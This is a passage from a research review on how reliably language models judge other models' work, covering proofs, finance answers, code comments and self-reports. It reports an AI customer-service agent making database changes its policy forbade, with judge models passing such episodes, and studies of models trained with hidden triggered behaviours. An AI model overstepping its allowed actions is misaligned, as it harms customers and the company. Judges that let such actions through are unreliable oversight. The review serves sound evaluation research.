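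An agreement rate of 68% therefore implies that q is 0.95, which would make GPT-5.5 far better than the experts. But the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 54%, where q is 0.6 and the judge is worse than the experts, to 80%. A perfect judge would agree with them only 70% of the time on average, so the result is consistent with anything from a poor judge to a perfect one. The majority verdict is also an unreliable reference. Five experts with p = 0.7 would pick the worse report by majority vote about 16% of the time, or in one or two of the ten pairs.

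Some pairs may also have no better report, in which case the experts were expressing a preference. The judge's 68% agreement with them would then show only that its preferences resemble theirs.

### Agents that break the rules

Tests of AI behaviour often have a record of what actually happened, so researchers can check the judge against that record as well as human opinion. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change the company's database, for example by cancelling a booking. A written policy states which changes the agent may make. Some customers ask for something the policy forbids, which the agent should refuse.

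In one episode, a customer asked for a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled the booking anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one, failed the episode. The judge read the transcript and passed the episode.

Im ran 2,160 such episodes, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as the agents. The main judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025. Its input included the conversation and the agent's actions, but not the policy or the correct outcome. It graded every episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Of the 1,007 episodes that failed under the benchmark's scoring, the judge passed 929. Because the judge so rarely changed its verdict, asking it again would hardly ever have exposed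 its errors.

The benchmark's scoring can be wrong too, so two people independently labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any automated verdict. They answered three questions about each one:

- whether the agent dealt with the customer's request correctly (kappa between the two people 0.69)
- whether it complied with the policy (kappa 0.31, after they had clarified the criterion and labelled this question again)
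- whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone (kappa 0.48).

The labellers, Im and a product manager at the same organisation, settled their disagreements in a meeting. The judge was therefore compared with careful readers of the policy rather than independent specialists. Im's figures, weighted to represent all the episodes, imply that the judge passed about 92% of the episodes in which the agent handled the request wrongly and failed about 3% of those in which the agent handled it correctly.

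In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent made a change the policy forbade. Im gave three judges the full transcripts of these and the other labelled episodes, either with or without the policy. The last column of the table covers the 55 episodes the labellers considered correct on all three questions.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
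| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026, was a clear improvement when it judged without the policy. Across all episodes, its leniency rate for handling the request was about 30% and its harshness rate about 23%. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but failed 73% of the correct episodes, so the first column alone gives a misleading picture of how well the policy worked.

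The policy leaves a lot to interpretation, which may have made Sol too strict. When the two labellers clarified their criterion, they decided that an episode complied if it ended in a permitted state, even if the agent had made and corrected missteps along the way. A judge that counts every misstep will fail such episodes. None of the four evaluators that Im ran on all the episodes did better on policy compliance than always answering "compliant", which is right 69% of the time. Low agreement between the human graders here makes it hard to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Im suggests turning each clause of the policy into a separate check on what the agent did, which is close to what PRBench does with legal advice.

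The rule-based check in the table uses no model. It fails an episode if the agent changed the database when the task required no change, or made no change when the task required one. Im counted a change as forbidden only if the labellers called the decision wrong and the task required no change. The rule flags every change made when none was required, so its perfect score on forbidden changes was guaranteed.

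A better test is the 53 episodes in which the labellers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the database. The rule caught only 24 of them because it can't detect a change that was necessary but had the wrong content. Sol caught 34 without the policy but raised more false alarms. GPT-4.1-mini caught between 6 and 9, depending on the setup. The individual rates are also imprecise because there were only 11 forbidden changes. Sol passed 6 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 28% to 79%.

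Larger studies have also found automated judges of agents unreliable. Im cites work by Advani on 9,876 episodes from the same benchmark, in which judges were poor at distinguishing failed from successful episodes. Their best area under the ROC curve was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A model can also misjudge an action because it hasn't seen the relevant part of the record. In some of Im's runs, GPT-4.1-mini checked each database change before the agent made it. In one retail episode, it repeatedly rejected a valid change on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status appeared 950 characters into a message, but the software had shown the model only the first 800. Cut-off text was not the main problem for the judges of finished episodes, whose agreement with the labels rose by at most 2 points when Im gave them full transcripts.

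### Models' reports about themselves

Researchers also use judges to interpret what models write about their own behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained models to behave oddly in particular circumstances, such as replying in French whenever a prompt contained a certain string. They tested two methods of getting a model to describe its hidden behaviour, their own and an earlier one called Introspection Adapters. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each self-report described the real behaviour. A second judge identified which of the wrong reports described a behaviour the model had invented. A third decided whether a correct report described a general tendency or merely repeated details from the training examples.

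In July 2026, the two researchers published an unusually thorough check of these judges. The raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of them saw the judge's verdict or knew which method had produced a report. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and each rater or group.

| Question for the judge | Reports sampled | First author | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Volunteers' majority |
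|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report describe the hidden behaviour? | 173 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Is a wrong report an invented behaviour? | 97 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Is a correct report general or narrow? | 69 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

On every question, the judge agreed most with the first author, who knew the subject best. The first judge would have looked poor if the volunteers had been the only raters, and fairly good if the author had been the only one. The author's expertise may explain the difference, but an author who helps to design a judge is also likely to share its interpretation of the question. On the first question, the first author and the two frontier models agreed more closely with one another (kappas of 0.64 to 0.66) than any of them did with the judge, which suggests that the judge made systematic errors.

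Agreement was highest on the first question, where the judge compared each report with a one-sentence description of the behaviour, and lowest on the third, which depends on how broad a claim must be to count as general. Both questions were applied to the same kinds of text from the same models, so the difference fits the pattern in medicine and law, where judges did best with narrow, explicit criteria.

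Even on the first question, the judge answered "yes" too often, about 25% more often than the majority of the human raters did. Its reliability depended heavily on the behaviour being judged. 25 of the raters' 28 votes supported its "yes" verdicts for the model that switched to French, but only 3 of 29 did for a model that phrased its replies as requests for cooperation.

Kutsyk and Zieliński used the raters' verdicts to re-estimate their main results. According to the judge, their method halved the share of reports in which a model invented a behaviour. After correction, the earlier method's rate was 1.3 to 1.7 times theirs, so the improvement is real but smaller. On the first question, the correction left the order of the two methods unchanged for six of the seven behaviours.

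The third judge had a much larger effect on the results. For a model trained to give false answers to trivia questions, the judge classified 420 of 500 reports as correct descriptions of a general tendency, but the corrected estimate is between 110 and 150. For another model, trained to name former German cities, the judge counted 37 such reports with Introspection Adapters and 13 with the new method. The corrected estimates are about 4 and 11, which reverses the order of the two methods.

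## Why default judges go wrong on hard tasks

When a judge passes a flawed proof or a wrong diagnosis, the verdict doesn't show why. The judge may not know the right answer, may approve anything it can't clearly fault, may be unable to separate answers of similar quality, or may favour text that resembles its own. These causes overlap, and only a few experiments vary one while holding the others fixed.

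### The judge can't answer the question

A judge without a reference has to work out what a correct answer looks like. If it gets that wrong, it tends to pass answers that make the same mistake.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions. Financial professionals wrote the questions and a worked answer to each. One question, for example, is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models answer all 200, which produced 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

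Five of the six models then served as judges. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate those it got right from those it got wrong. They also varied the reference the judge received. The table shows Cohen's kappa between judge and experts when the judge graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
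|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
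| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, agreement was close to chance on the questions that the judge had got wrong. Giving GPT-4o the expert's reference raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same questions and responses, so the low agreement was mainly due to the judge not knowing the answer. The low agreement alone wouldn't prove this, because those questions are probably harder to grade for other reasons too, and kappa tends to be low when most responses deserve the same grade.

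The reference answer has to be correct. The researchers edited the experts' references to make their conclusions wrong, then compared the results on questions that GPT-4o could answer. The judges' overall kappa was 0.21 with the wrong references, 0.46 with none and 0.69 with the experts' originals. References that GPT-4o wrote and experts verified gave 0.61, so a model can write the reference if someone checks it. Checking is necessary because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references supplied with the MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

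The human graders used the same references as the judges, which may inflate the gain. If a reference was wrong, both could make the same mistake, and that would count as agreement.

Being able to answer the question also isn't enough. GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly. In QEDBench, Gemini 3.0 Pro very likely passed flawed proofs of problems it could solve. Experts passed 86.4% of the proofs it wrote, which leaves about 37 problems it failed to solve. The five models could have written at most about 185 flawed proofs of those problems, out of roughly 440 flawed proofs in total. As a judge with the course rubric, Gemini passed about 180 flawed proofs. To have erred only on problems it couldn't solve, it would have had to pass nearly every flawed proof of those 37 and catch every flawed proof of the others.

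### A tendency to approve

Gonzalez and colleagues compare the leniency they found with a result from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. In this report's terms, the judges' harshness rate was below 4% and their leniency rate was above 75%.

The task was much easier than a university-level proof. Fourteen models wrote comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs the students had written. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong fix or refer to code that wasn't in the program. Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 comments by six of the models and found about 7.6% invalid.

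A high leniency rate can arise in two ways. Suppose a judge forms an impression of each comment's quality and passes the comment if the impression is above some cut-off. The judge will pass many invalid comments if the cut-off is low, but also if valid and invalid comments make much the same impression. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for decisions of this kind, measures how well a judge separates the two groups:

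d′ = z(share of valid comments passed) − z(share of invalid comments passed)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A judge that passes 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones has a d′ of 1.08. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge in the study, passed 83.8% of valid comments and 46.5% of invalid ones, which gives a d′ of 1.07. If the model's assumptions hold, Gemini was no better than the first judge at telling valid comments from invalid ones and only had a higher cut-off for passing them. Given one comment of each kind, either judge would rate the valid one higher about 78% of the time.

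Comparing the judges by accuracy would hide this and favour the first, more lenient judge. With 7.6% of comments invalid, it is right about 91% of the time and Gemini about 81%.

The prompt may have contributed to the judges' leniency. Its worked example showed a "valid" verdict, and it presented the comments as a teaching assistant's, though with a warning that they might be wrong. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether a different example would have made the judges stricter.

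Language models can also be too harsh, as GPT-5 was on some other tasks, and a tendency to approve can't fully explain o3's scores on ProofBench. With no reference or marking scheme, o3 overscored the weakest proofs, those worth 0–2 points, by an average of 1.7 points. But it gave the best proofs, worth 5–7, about 0.8 points less than it did with that material. Ma and colleagues conclude that the judge couldn't tell how far a proof had progressed. Such a judge will give too many middling scores, which are too high for bad proofs and too low for good ones. Because the average proof in ProofBench scored at most 3.09 out of 7 in any competition, these errors make the judge too generous overall.

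Asking more judges doesn't help much if they all miss the same flaws. A majority vote among the 14 judges of programming comments caught only 19.2% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge. If each judge had independently accepted 75% of them, about 2% would have. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same problem among more accurate judges. Its frontier judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when they came from different companies.

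Jain and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of invalid comments while still passing 95.5% of valid ones, but choosing four as the threshold required human labels. The other remedy corrects the overall result rather than individual verdicts. It assumes that

share passed by the judge = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

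where g is the share of a model's comments that are valid, v⁺ is the share of valid comments that the judge passes, and v⁻ is the share of invalid comments that it rejects. A regression estimates these quantities for all models and judges together, using human labels for some of the models to anchor the results. With labels for five models, it estimated g for the sixth to within about 1.2 percentage points. Without any labels, its largest error was 15.8 points.

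This makes the judges' scores usable, but it doesn't identify which comments are wrong. It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model's comments. That assumption needs to be checked on each new task, because GPT-5 was biased toward harshness when grading one set of olympiad proofs and toward leniency on another.

### Answers of similar quality

Judges have more trouble when the answers differ only slightly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with SAGE, a test that needs no human labels because it checks a judge's verdicts for contradictions. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and can declare a tie.

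Intra-pair instability, the local measure, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Total order violation, the global measure, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever the order of presentation. Each preference is stable, but no ranking fits all three. To make them fit, one preference must be reversed, which changes two verdicts, one for each order.

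Feng and colleagues built two sets of answers to the same questions. In the easy set, the answers come from six models that range from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers. The table shows the results for five of the 13 judges and for a group of graduate students who compared answers to 50 of the questions.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Violations, easy | Violations, hard |
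|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

Feng and colleagues report that both measures rose by about 200% from the easy set to the hard set. Average instability across all 13 judges rose from 15% to 41%.

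The two measures mostly capture the same fault. If the verdict on a pair depends on the order, at least one of its two verdicts has to change to make them agree. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro was unstable on 25% of the 15 pairs per question. That alone requires an average of at least 3.75 changes per question, and the total was 4.08. So nearly all of its contradictions came from sensitivity to order rather than circular preferences. The same is true of the other judges.

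The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of closeness. Gemini, a capable model, wrote every answer in the hard set, so those answers are also better on average than the easy ones. When the researchers replaced them with answers from Qwen3-235B, a model of similar ability, the results for the one judge they tested changed by only 0.5%. That rules out a quirk of Gemini's writing as the cause, but good answers may still be harder to judge in general.

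An unstable verdict isn't necessarily an important mistake, either. If two answers are equally good, the judge should call a tie, but picking one at random does little harm. A stable judge can also be inaccurate, as Im's customer-service judge was. Still, the 13 judges' instability tracked their error rates on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89). SAGE is therefore a cheap way to reject unreliable judges, but experts still have to check the ones that pass.

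Feng and colleagues attribute much of the instability to "situational preference", meaning that a judge changes its criteria depending on the answers it sees. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers. Instability fell by 16.1% and violations by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to be part of the problem, but most of the instability remained.

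They also argue that the students' results cast doubt on human labels as a gold standard. The comparison with the models isn't quite fair to the students, because different people saw the two orders of each pair. The human figure therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people, while each model's figure reflects only its own inconsistency. But the students' results do show that people disagree more about close answers. When a judge agrees less with experts on such answers, the experts may also agree less with each other, so the gap between the two agreement rates may not have grown.

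### Favouring its own family

Judges might also score models from their own family too highly, as when one version of Gemini grades another. This bias is hard to separate from real differences in quality.

In ProofBench, three of the judges had also written the proofs. Each judge's average error was largest on its own proofs, even when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how many points out of 7 their scores were above or below the experts'.

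| Judge | o3's proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini appears strongly biased toward its own proofs, which it overscored by 1.42 points, compared with an average of only 0.18 for the other models' proofs. But o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also overscored Gemini's proofs by more than they overscored o3's, so something about Gemini's proofs misled every judge. The proofs' lower quality may be part of the reason. Experts gave o3 the highest average score in five of the six competitions, and judges that overrate weak proofs will overrate the models that write more of them.

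Gonzalez and colleagues allowed for such differences in QEDBench with a regression that predicts a judge's score. It includes the experts' score, the judge's usual strictness, a term for each proof that captures anything affecting all judges alike, and a bonus when the judge and the model that wrote the proof belong to the same family. On the scale from 0 to 1, the estimated bonus was −0.014 for DeepSeek, −0.009 for GPT, −0.002 for Claude and +0.033 for Gemini.

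A similar correction brings the ProofBench result much closer to these estimates. If each bias in the table is the sum of the judge's overall leniency, the amount by which judges overrate that model's proofs, and a same-family bonus, then the bonus that best fits the nine numbers is 0.38 points out of 7, or about 0.05 on QEDBench's scale. This estimate is rough, since it uses averages and has no margin of error. Some of the remaining difference may be because the ProofBench judges graded their own proofs. In QEDBench, only Gemini 3.0 Pro did so, and Gemini was the only family with a positive bonus.

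Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how misleading the uncorrected comparison can be. Judges from four families of open models compared answers to general chat questions, and none judged its own output. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than it supported other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi's. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The researchers then held the answers fixed and compared the judges:

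same-family lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

The lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four model families, and was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Controlling for quality with human verdicts barely changed the lift.

Familiarity may explain much of judges' bias toward their own model family. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%, though they don't claim that this proves the cause. If judges respond to the text itself, hiding the author's name won't help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding names removed only about 8% of the bias.

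Other controlled studies disagree about whether the bias exists. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that recent Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference after controlling for difficulty and quality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues that tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. So the effect probably varies by judge, and it's too small to explain the leniency rates in QEDBench.

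Some apparent favouritism may come from gaps in the judge's knowledge. In the finance study, judges were more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The same mistake that leads a model to give a wrong answer will also lead it to approve that answer. Giving judges an expert's reference narrowed the difference, as we would expect if missing knowledge were part of the cause.

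### When more information isn't enough

Researchers can find out which of a judge's errors come from missing information by giving it a correct reference and having it regrade the answers it misgraded. A correct reference fixed most of GPT-4o's grading errors on finance questions it couldn't answer itself.

Other errors persist even when the judge has the information it needs. Some of the small medical judges had the correct diagnosis and still approved most of the failed answers. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which their best grader's scores differed from the experts' by at least two points in two of five runs. The grader had both a reference solution and a marking scheme, but it sometimes rewarded a proof for following the outline of the marking scheme even though the central claim was false, or treated a fatal error as a minor gap. It was also sometimes too harsh, for example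 when it deducted points twice for the same flaw.

The judge's written explanation can help show how to fix these errors, although a model can write an explanation to fit a score it has already chosen. If the explanation never mentions the flaw, the judge probably didn't find it, and a more capable model may. In *Hard2Verify*, for example, GPT-5 rejected most of the flawed solutions that GPT-4.1 passed. If the explanation identifies the flaw but the answer still passes, as often happened in QEDBench, the judge is giving the flaw too little weight, and training on expert labels could correct that.

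Setting a stricter pass mark takes fewer resources than training, but it also rejects more good answers. In the d′ calculation above, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower leniency rate than the typical judge (46.5% compared with 75%) but a higher harshness rate (16.2% compared with 4%). Lowering both rates requires a judge that is better at telling good answers from bad ones.

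## Giving the judge reference solutions, marking schemes and repeated runs

An untrained judge tells good answers from bad ones better when its prompt contains facts about the problem. The most detailed evidence comes from ProofBench, the 435 competition proofs that experts scored from 0 to 7. Ma and colleagues used these proofs to compare judges that differed in the underlying model, the material supplied with each proof, the grading instructions and the number of steps. They combined the choices that worked best into a judge called ProofGrader.

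### What the extra material adds

Six models graded the proofs under four conditions. Besides the problem and the proof, each model received a reference solution, the problem's marking scheme, both, or neither. The table shows the mean absolute error in points.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
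| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

With both a reference solution and a marking scheme, 76.5% of o3's scores were within one point of the experts', up from 49.5% with neither. Two experts were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, so by this measure the added material closed about 71% of the gap between o3 and the experts (27 of 38 percentage points). The 71% is rough because the experts double-graded only some of the proofs.

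The marking scheme alone cut the average error of the six models from 2.21 to 1.26 points, while a reference solution alone cut it to 1.88. Adding the reference to the scheme helped only o3. The other five models graded less accurately and more generously. Gemini's signed bias, for example, rose from +0.15 to +0.63. Most of these differences are within the margin of error for a single model, but Ospanov and colleagues also found that judges with both documents tended to grade too high, perhaps because they rewarded resemblance to the reference.

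Ma and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that the choice of model matters much more than the material the judge is given. DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme was more accurate than o3 without one, and the average gain from the scheme (0.94 points) was larger than the gap between the best and worst models that had it (0.81).

The material helped most where o3 couldn't solve the problem itself. On problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or fewer, o3 scored proofs an average of 1.4 points higher without the material than with it. In one case, a proof of a Putnam problem relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers involved. o3 identified the failure and gave 1 point when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, but called the proof "essentially correct" and gave 7 when it didn't. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs whose scores differed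 most with and without the material, and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

### Facts about the problem and demands for strictness

Changing the instructions had much less effect. With both documents in the prompt, Ma and colleagues tested three instructions: a basic one with little guidance, a flexible one that allowed equal credit for valid alternative methods, and a strict one that penalised any departure from the marking scheme. The strict instruction reduced the error of o4-mini and Gemini by about 0.1 points but increased o3's by 0.13.

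It lowered the average scores of all three judges by 0.3 to 0.4 points. That helped o4-mini and Gemini, which had been too generous, but made o3, which had almost no bias before, too harsh. It didn't help any of them rank proofs of the same problem correctly. Kendall's tau between judge and experts fell from 0.50 to 0.46 for o3, from 0.48 to 0.44 for o4-mini and from 0.53 to 0.48 for Gemini.

This helps to explain why marking schemes mattered so much in ProofBench while switching rubrics did so little in QEDBench. A marking scheme contains facts about the problem, such as which lemma the argument depends on and how much a proof is worth without it. Switching between the two QEDBench rubrics changed how much a proof had to spell out but gave the judge little new information about the problem. Requiring more detail mostly lowers the scores of sound and flawed proofs alike, without helping the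 judge notice that a lemma is false.

Splitting the grading into stages, without giving the judge any new information, had mixed results for a similar reason. In one design, the judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then used that list to choose a score. The error fell from 1.367 to 1.245 for o4-mini and from 1.357 to 1.299 for DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 0.964 to 1.065 for o3. Again, all three judges gave lower scores, which helped only the two that had been too generous. In another design, the judge criticised its own evaluation before giving a final verdict. This reduced o3's error slightly, from 1.107 to 1.058, but increased o4-mini's from 1.400 to 1.424.

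### Testing the ProofGrader result

ProofGrader is o3 given a reference solution, a marking scheme and the flexible instruction. It grades each proof five times independently and takes the median. Its mean absolute error is 0.926, compared with an average of 0.981 for the five single runs and 0.944 for the best of them. Repetition removed about 0.05 points of error, whereas the reference solution and marking scheme removed about 0.7. Taking a median reduces random variation between runs, but it can't correct a mistake that o3 makes every time.

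Ma and colleagues chose these settings on the same 435 proofs that they used to report the judge's accuracy. Luck usually contributes to the best result among many settings, so the true error is probably a little higher. Marking schemes helped all six models and two open models that the researchers tested separately, so luck can't explain that benefit, though it could explain the smaller choices. For example, the mean of five runs had an error of 0.940, and the 95% margin of error for a single run of o3 was about 0.12.

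A more serious objection is that the judge and the experts used the same marking schemes. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 the reference solutions and new marking schemes for the same problems.

| Material given to o3 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.680 |
| Reference solution only | 1.330 |
| Reference and a new scheme by o3 | 1.196 |
| Reference and a new scheme by Gemini | 1.156 |
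| Reference and the experts' scheme | 0.964 |

About 70% of the total improvement remained after the scheme was changed. But the schemes' contribution on top of the reference shrank from 0.37 points to 0.13 or 0.17, so more than half of it came from dividing the points the way the experts did. Using the panel's scheme is fair if the aim is to reproduce that panel's grades, since a new human grader would need it too. But the judge would match experts who had used a different scheme less closely than the error of 0.926 suggests. The ranking of the proofs was less affected, with a Kendall's tau of 0.52 under Gemini's new scheme and 0.50 under the original.

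The grading software also let the experts consult an AI-generated judgment of each proof. If they often did so, some of their agreement with the judge may come from these suggestions, as it did with Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers.

The size of the error also depends on the proofs. On 36 problems attempted by two much weaker models, ProofGrader's error was only 0.431. About 70% of those proofs deserved a 0, and a program that gave every proof a 0 would have had an error of about 0.85.

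### Picking the best of 16 proofs

Ma and colleagues also tested ProofGrader on new proofs. For each of 29 problems from 2025, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and experts scored all 464. Each judge then selected the proof it rated highest for each problem. ProofGrader's selections had an average expert score of 4.14. A judge that could only label proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and choosing by the experts' own scores gave 4.62. The share of the gap that ProofGrader closed is

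(4.14 − 2.48) / (4.62 − 2.48) = 1.66 / 2.14 = 78%

The baseline is weak because a judge with only two labels can't rank the proofs it marks correct. In ProofBench, o3's single proofs of 2025 problems averaged about 2.8 points, so the baseline's selections seem to have been no better than random. The 78% is best understood as the share of the possible improvement over random choice.

The test confirms the earlier ranking of the settings, with the judge given both documents beating the one given only a reference, which beat the one given neither. ProofGrader also beat a tournament in which o3 compared all 120 pairs of proofs for each problem, even though it needed only 80 gradings. But the new proofs aren't a completely independent check. The problems are probably the same, since ProofBench also contains exactly 29 from 2025, and o3 was grading its own proofs. The test also rewards ranking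 proofs correctly more than scoring them accurately.

### Rubrics that the judge writes itself

Most evaluators don't have the marking scheme that their experts used. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, had the judge derive one from published solutions instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro did all the work, in five steps:

1. Sort the known solutions to a problem into groups by approach.
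2. Find the group most similar to the answer.
3. Break that group's solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide 7 points among the steps.
5. Look for errors and for contradictions with the reference, then award points.

Matching the answer to a similar solution is useful because a single reference gives a judge little help with a proof that takes another route. The grouping, analysis and rubrics can be reused for every answer to the same problem, so only the second and fifth steps have to be repeated for each one.

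The researchers tested this on model-written solutions to the 2025 international and US olympiads, taken from the website MathArena, and on 90 solutions to problems once shortlisted for the international olympiad. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa.

| What the judge used | MathArena: error | MathArena: kappa | Shortlist: error | Shortlist: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer only | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
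| Similar reference solution | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Reference and derived rubric | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Same, more points for less obvious ideas | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Same, points for results proved | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, Gemini did worse than a program that gave every answer the average score, which would have had errors of 1.87 and 1.68. It could recognise complete proofs but almost never scored an incomplete one below 3. Adding only the reference solution changed little on MathArena. The marking scheme made the larger difference on both sets, even though the human graders hadn't used it. This weakens the objection that marking schemes help only because they match how the experts divided the points.

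The five steps worked better than the staged designs in ProofBench, probably because they brought in outside solutions rather than asking the judge to reconsider what it already had. But more elaborate rubrics weren't always better, and a version that combined the last two in the table had errors of 1.50 and 1.36. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written the shortlist answers, and the researchers compared the designs on the same data they used to report the results.

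A reference may help mainly by revealing the final answer. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) tested judges with "privileged information", meaning material available to the judge but not to the models being graded. Experts compared 136 pairs of answers to olympiad-level problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts was 0.34 without the reference solution and 0.71 with it. A program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60, higher than all but three of the judges that had the reference. This result may not carry over to the many proofs that have no final answer to check. The paper describes 0.71 as approaching expert quality, but its main text gives no correlation between experts on these pairs.

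The same study found that giving a judge the reference can matter more than the choice of model. Smaller models with the reference, such as Gemma 2 27B, beat every larger model without it. In a separate test with questions about images, human graders also improved when they received reference material. The material did not remove every bias in that test. Without it, 43.3% of the judge's errors fitted a preference for its own answers, compared with 45.5% with it. Since the judge made fewer errors overall with the material, the number of such errors may still have fallen.

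### One rubric or a longer procedure

Outside mathematics, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found that elaborate procedures often made judges worse. The researchers, at the policy institute RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric:

- a single rubric, which the judge applies in one step
- metaprompting, in which a model first rewrites the rubric
- a list of items, which the judge marks one at a time
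- criteria decomposition, in which a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria and an algorithm sets their weights
- prompt optimisation with DSPy, a program that rewrites the instructions to reduce errors on a set of graded examples.

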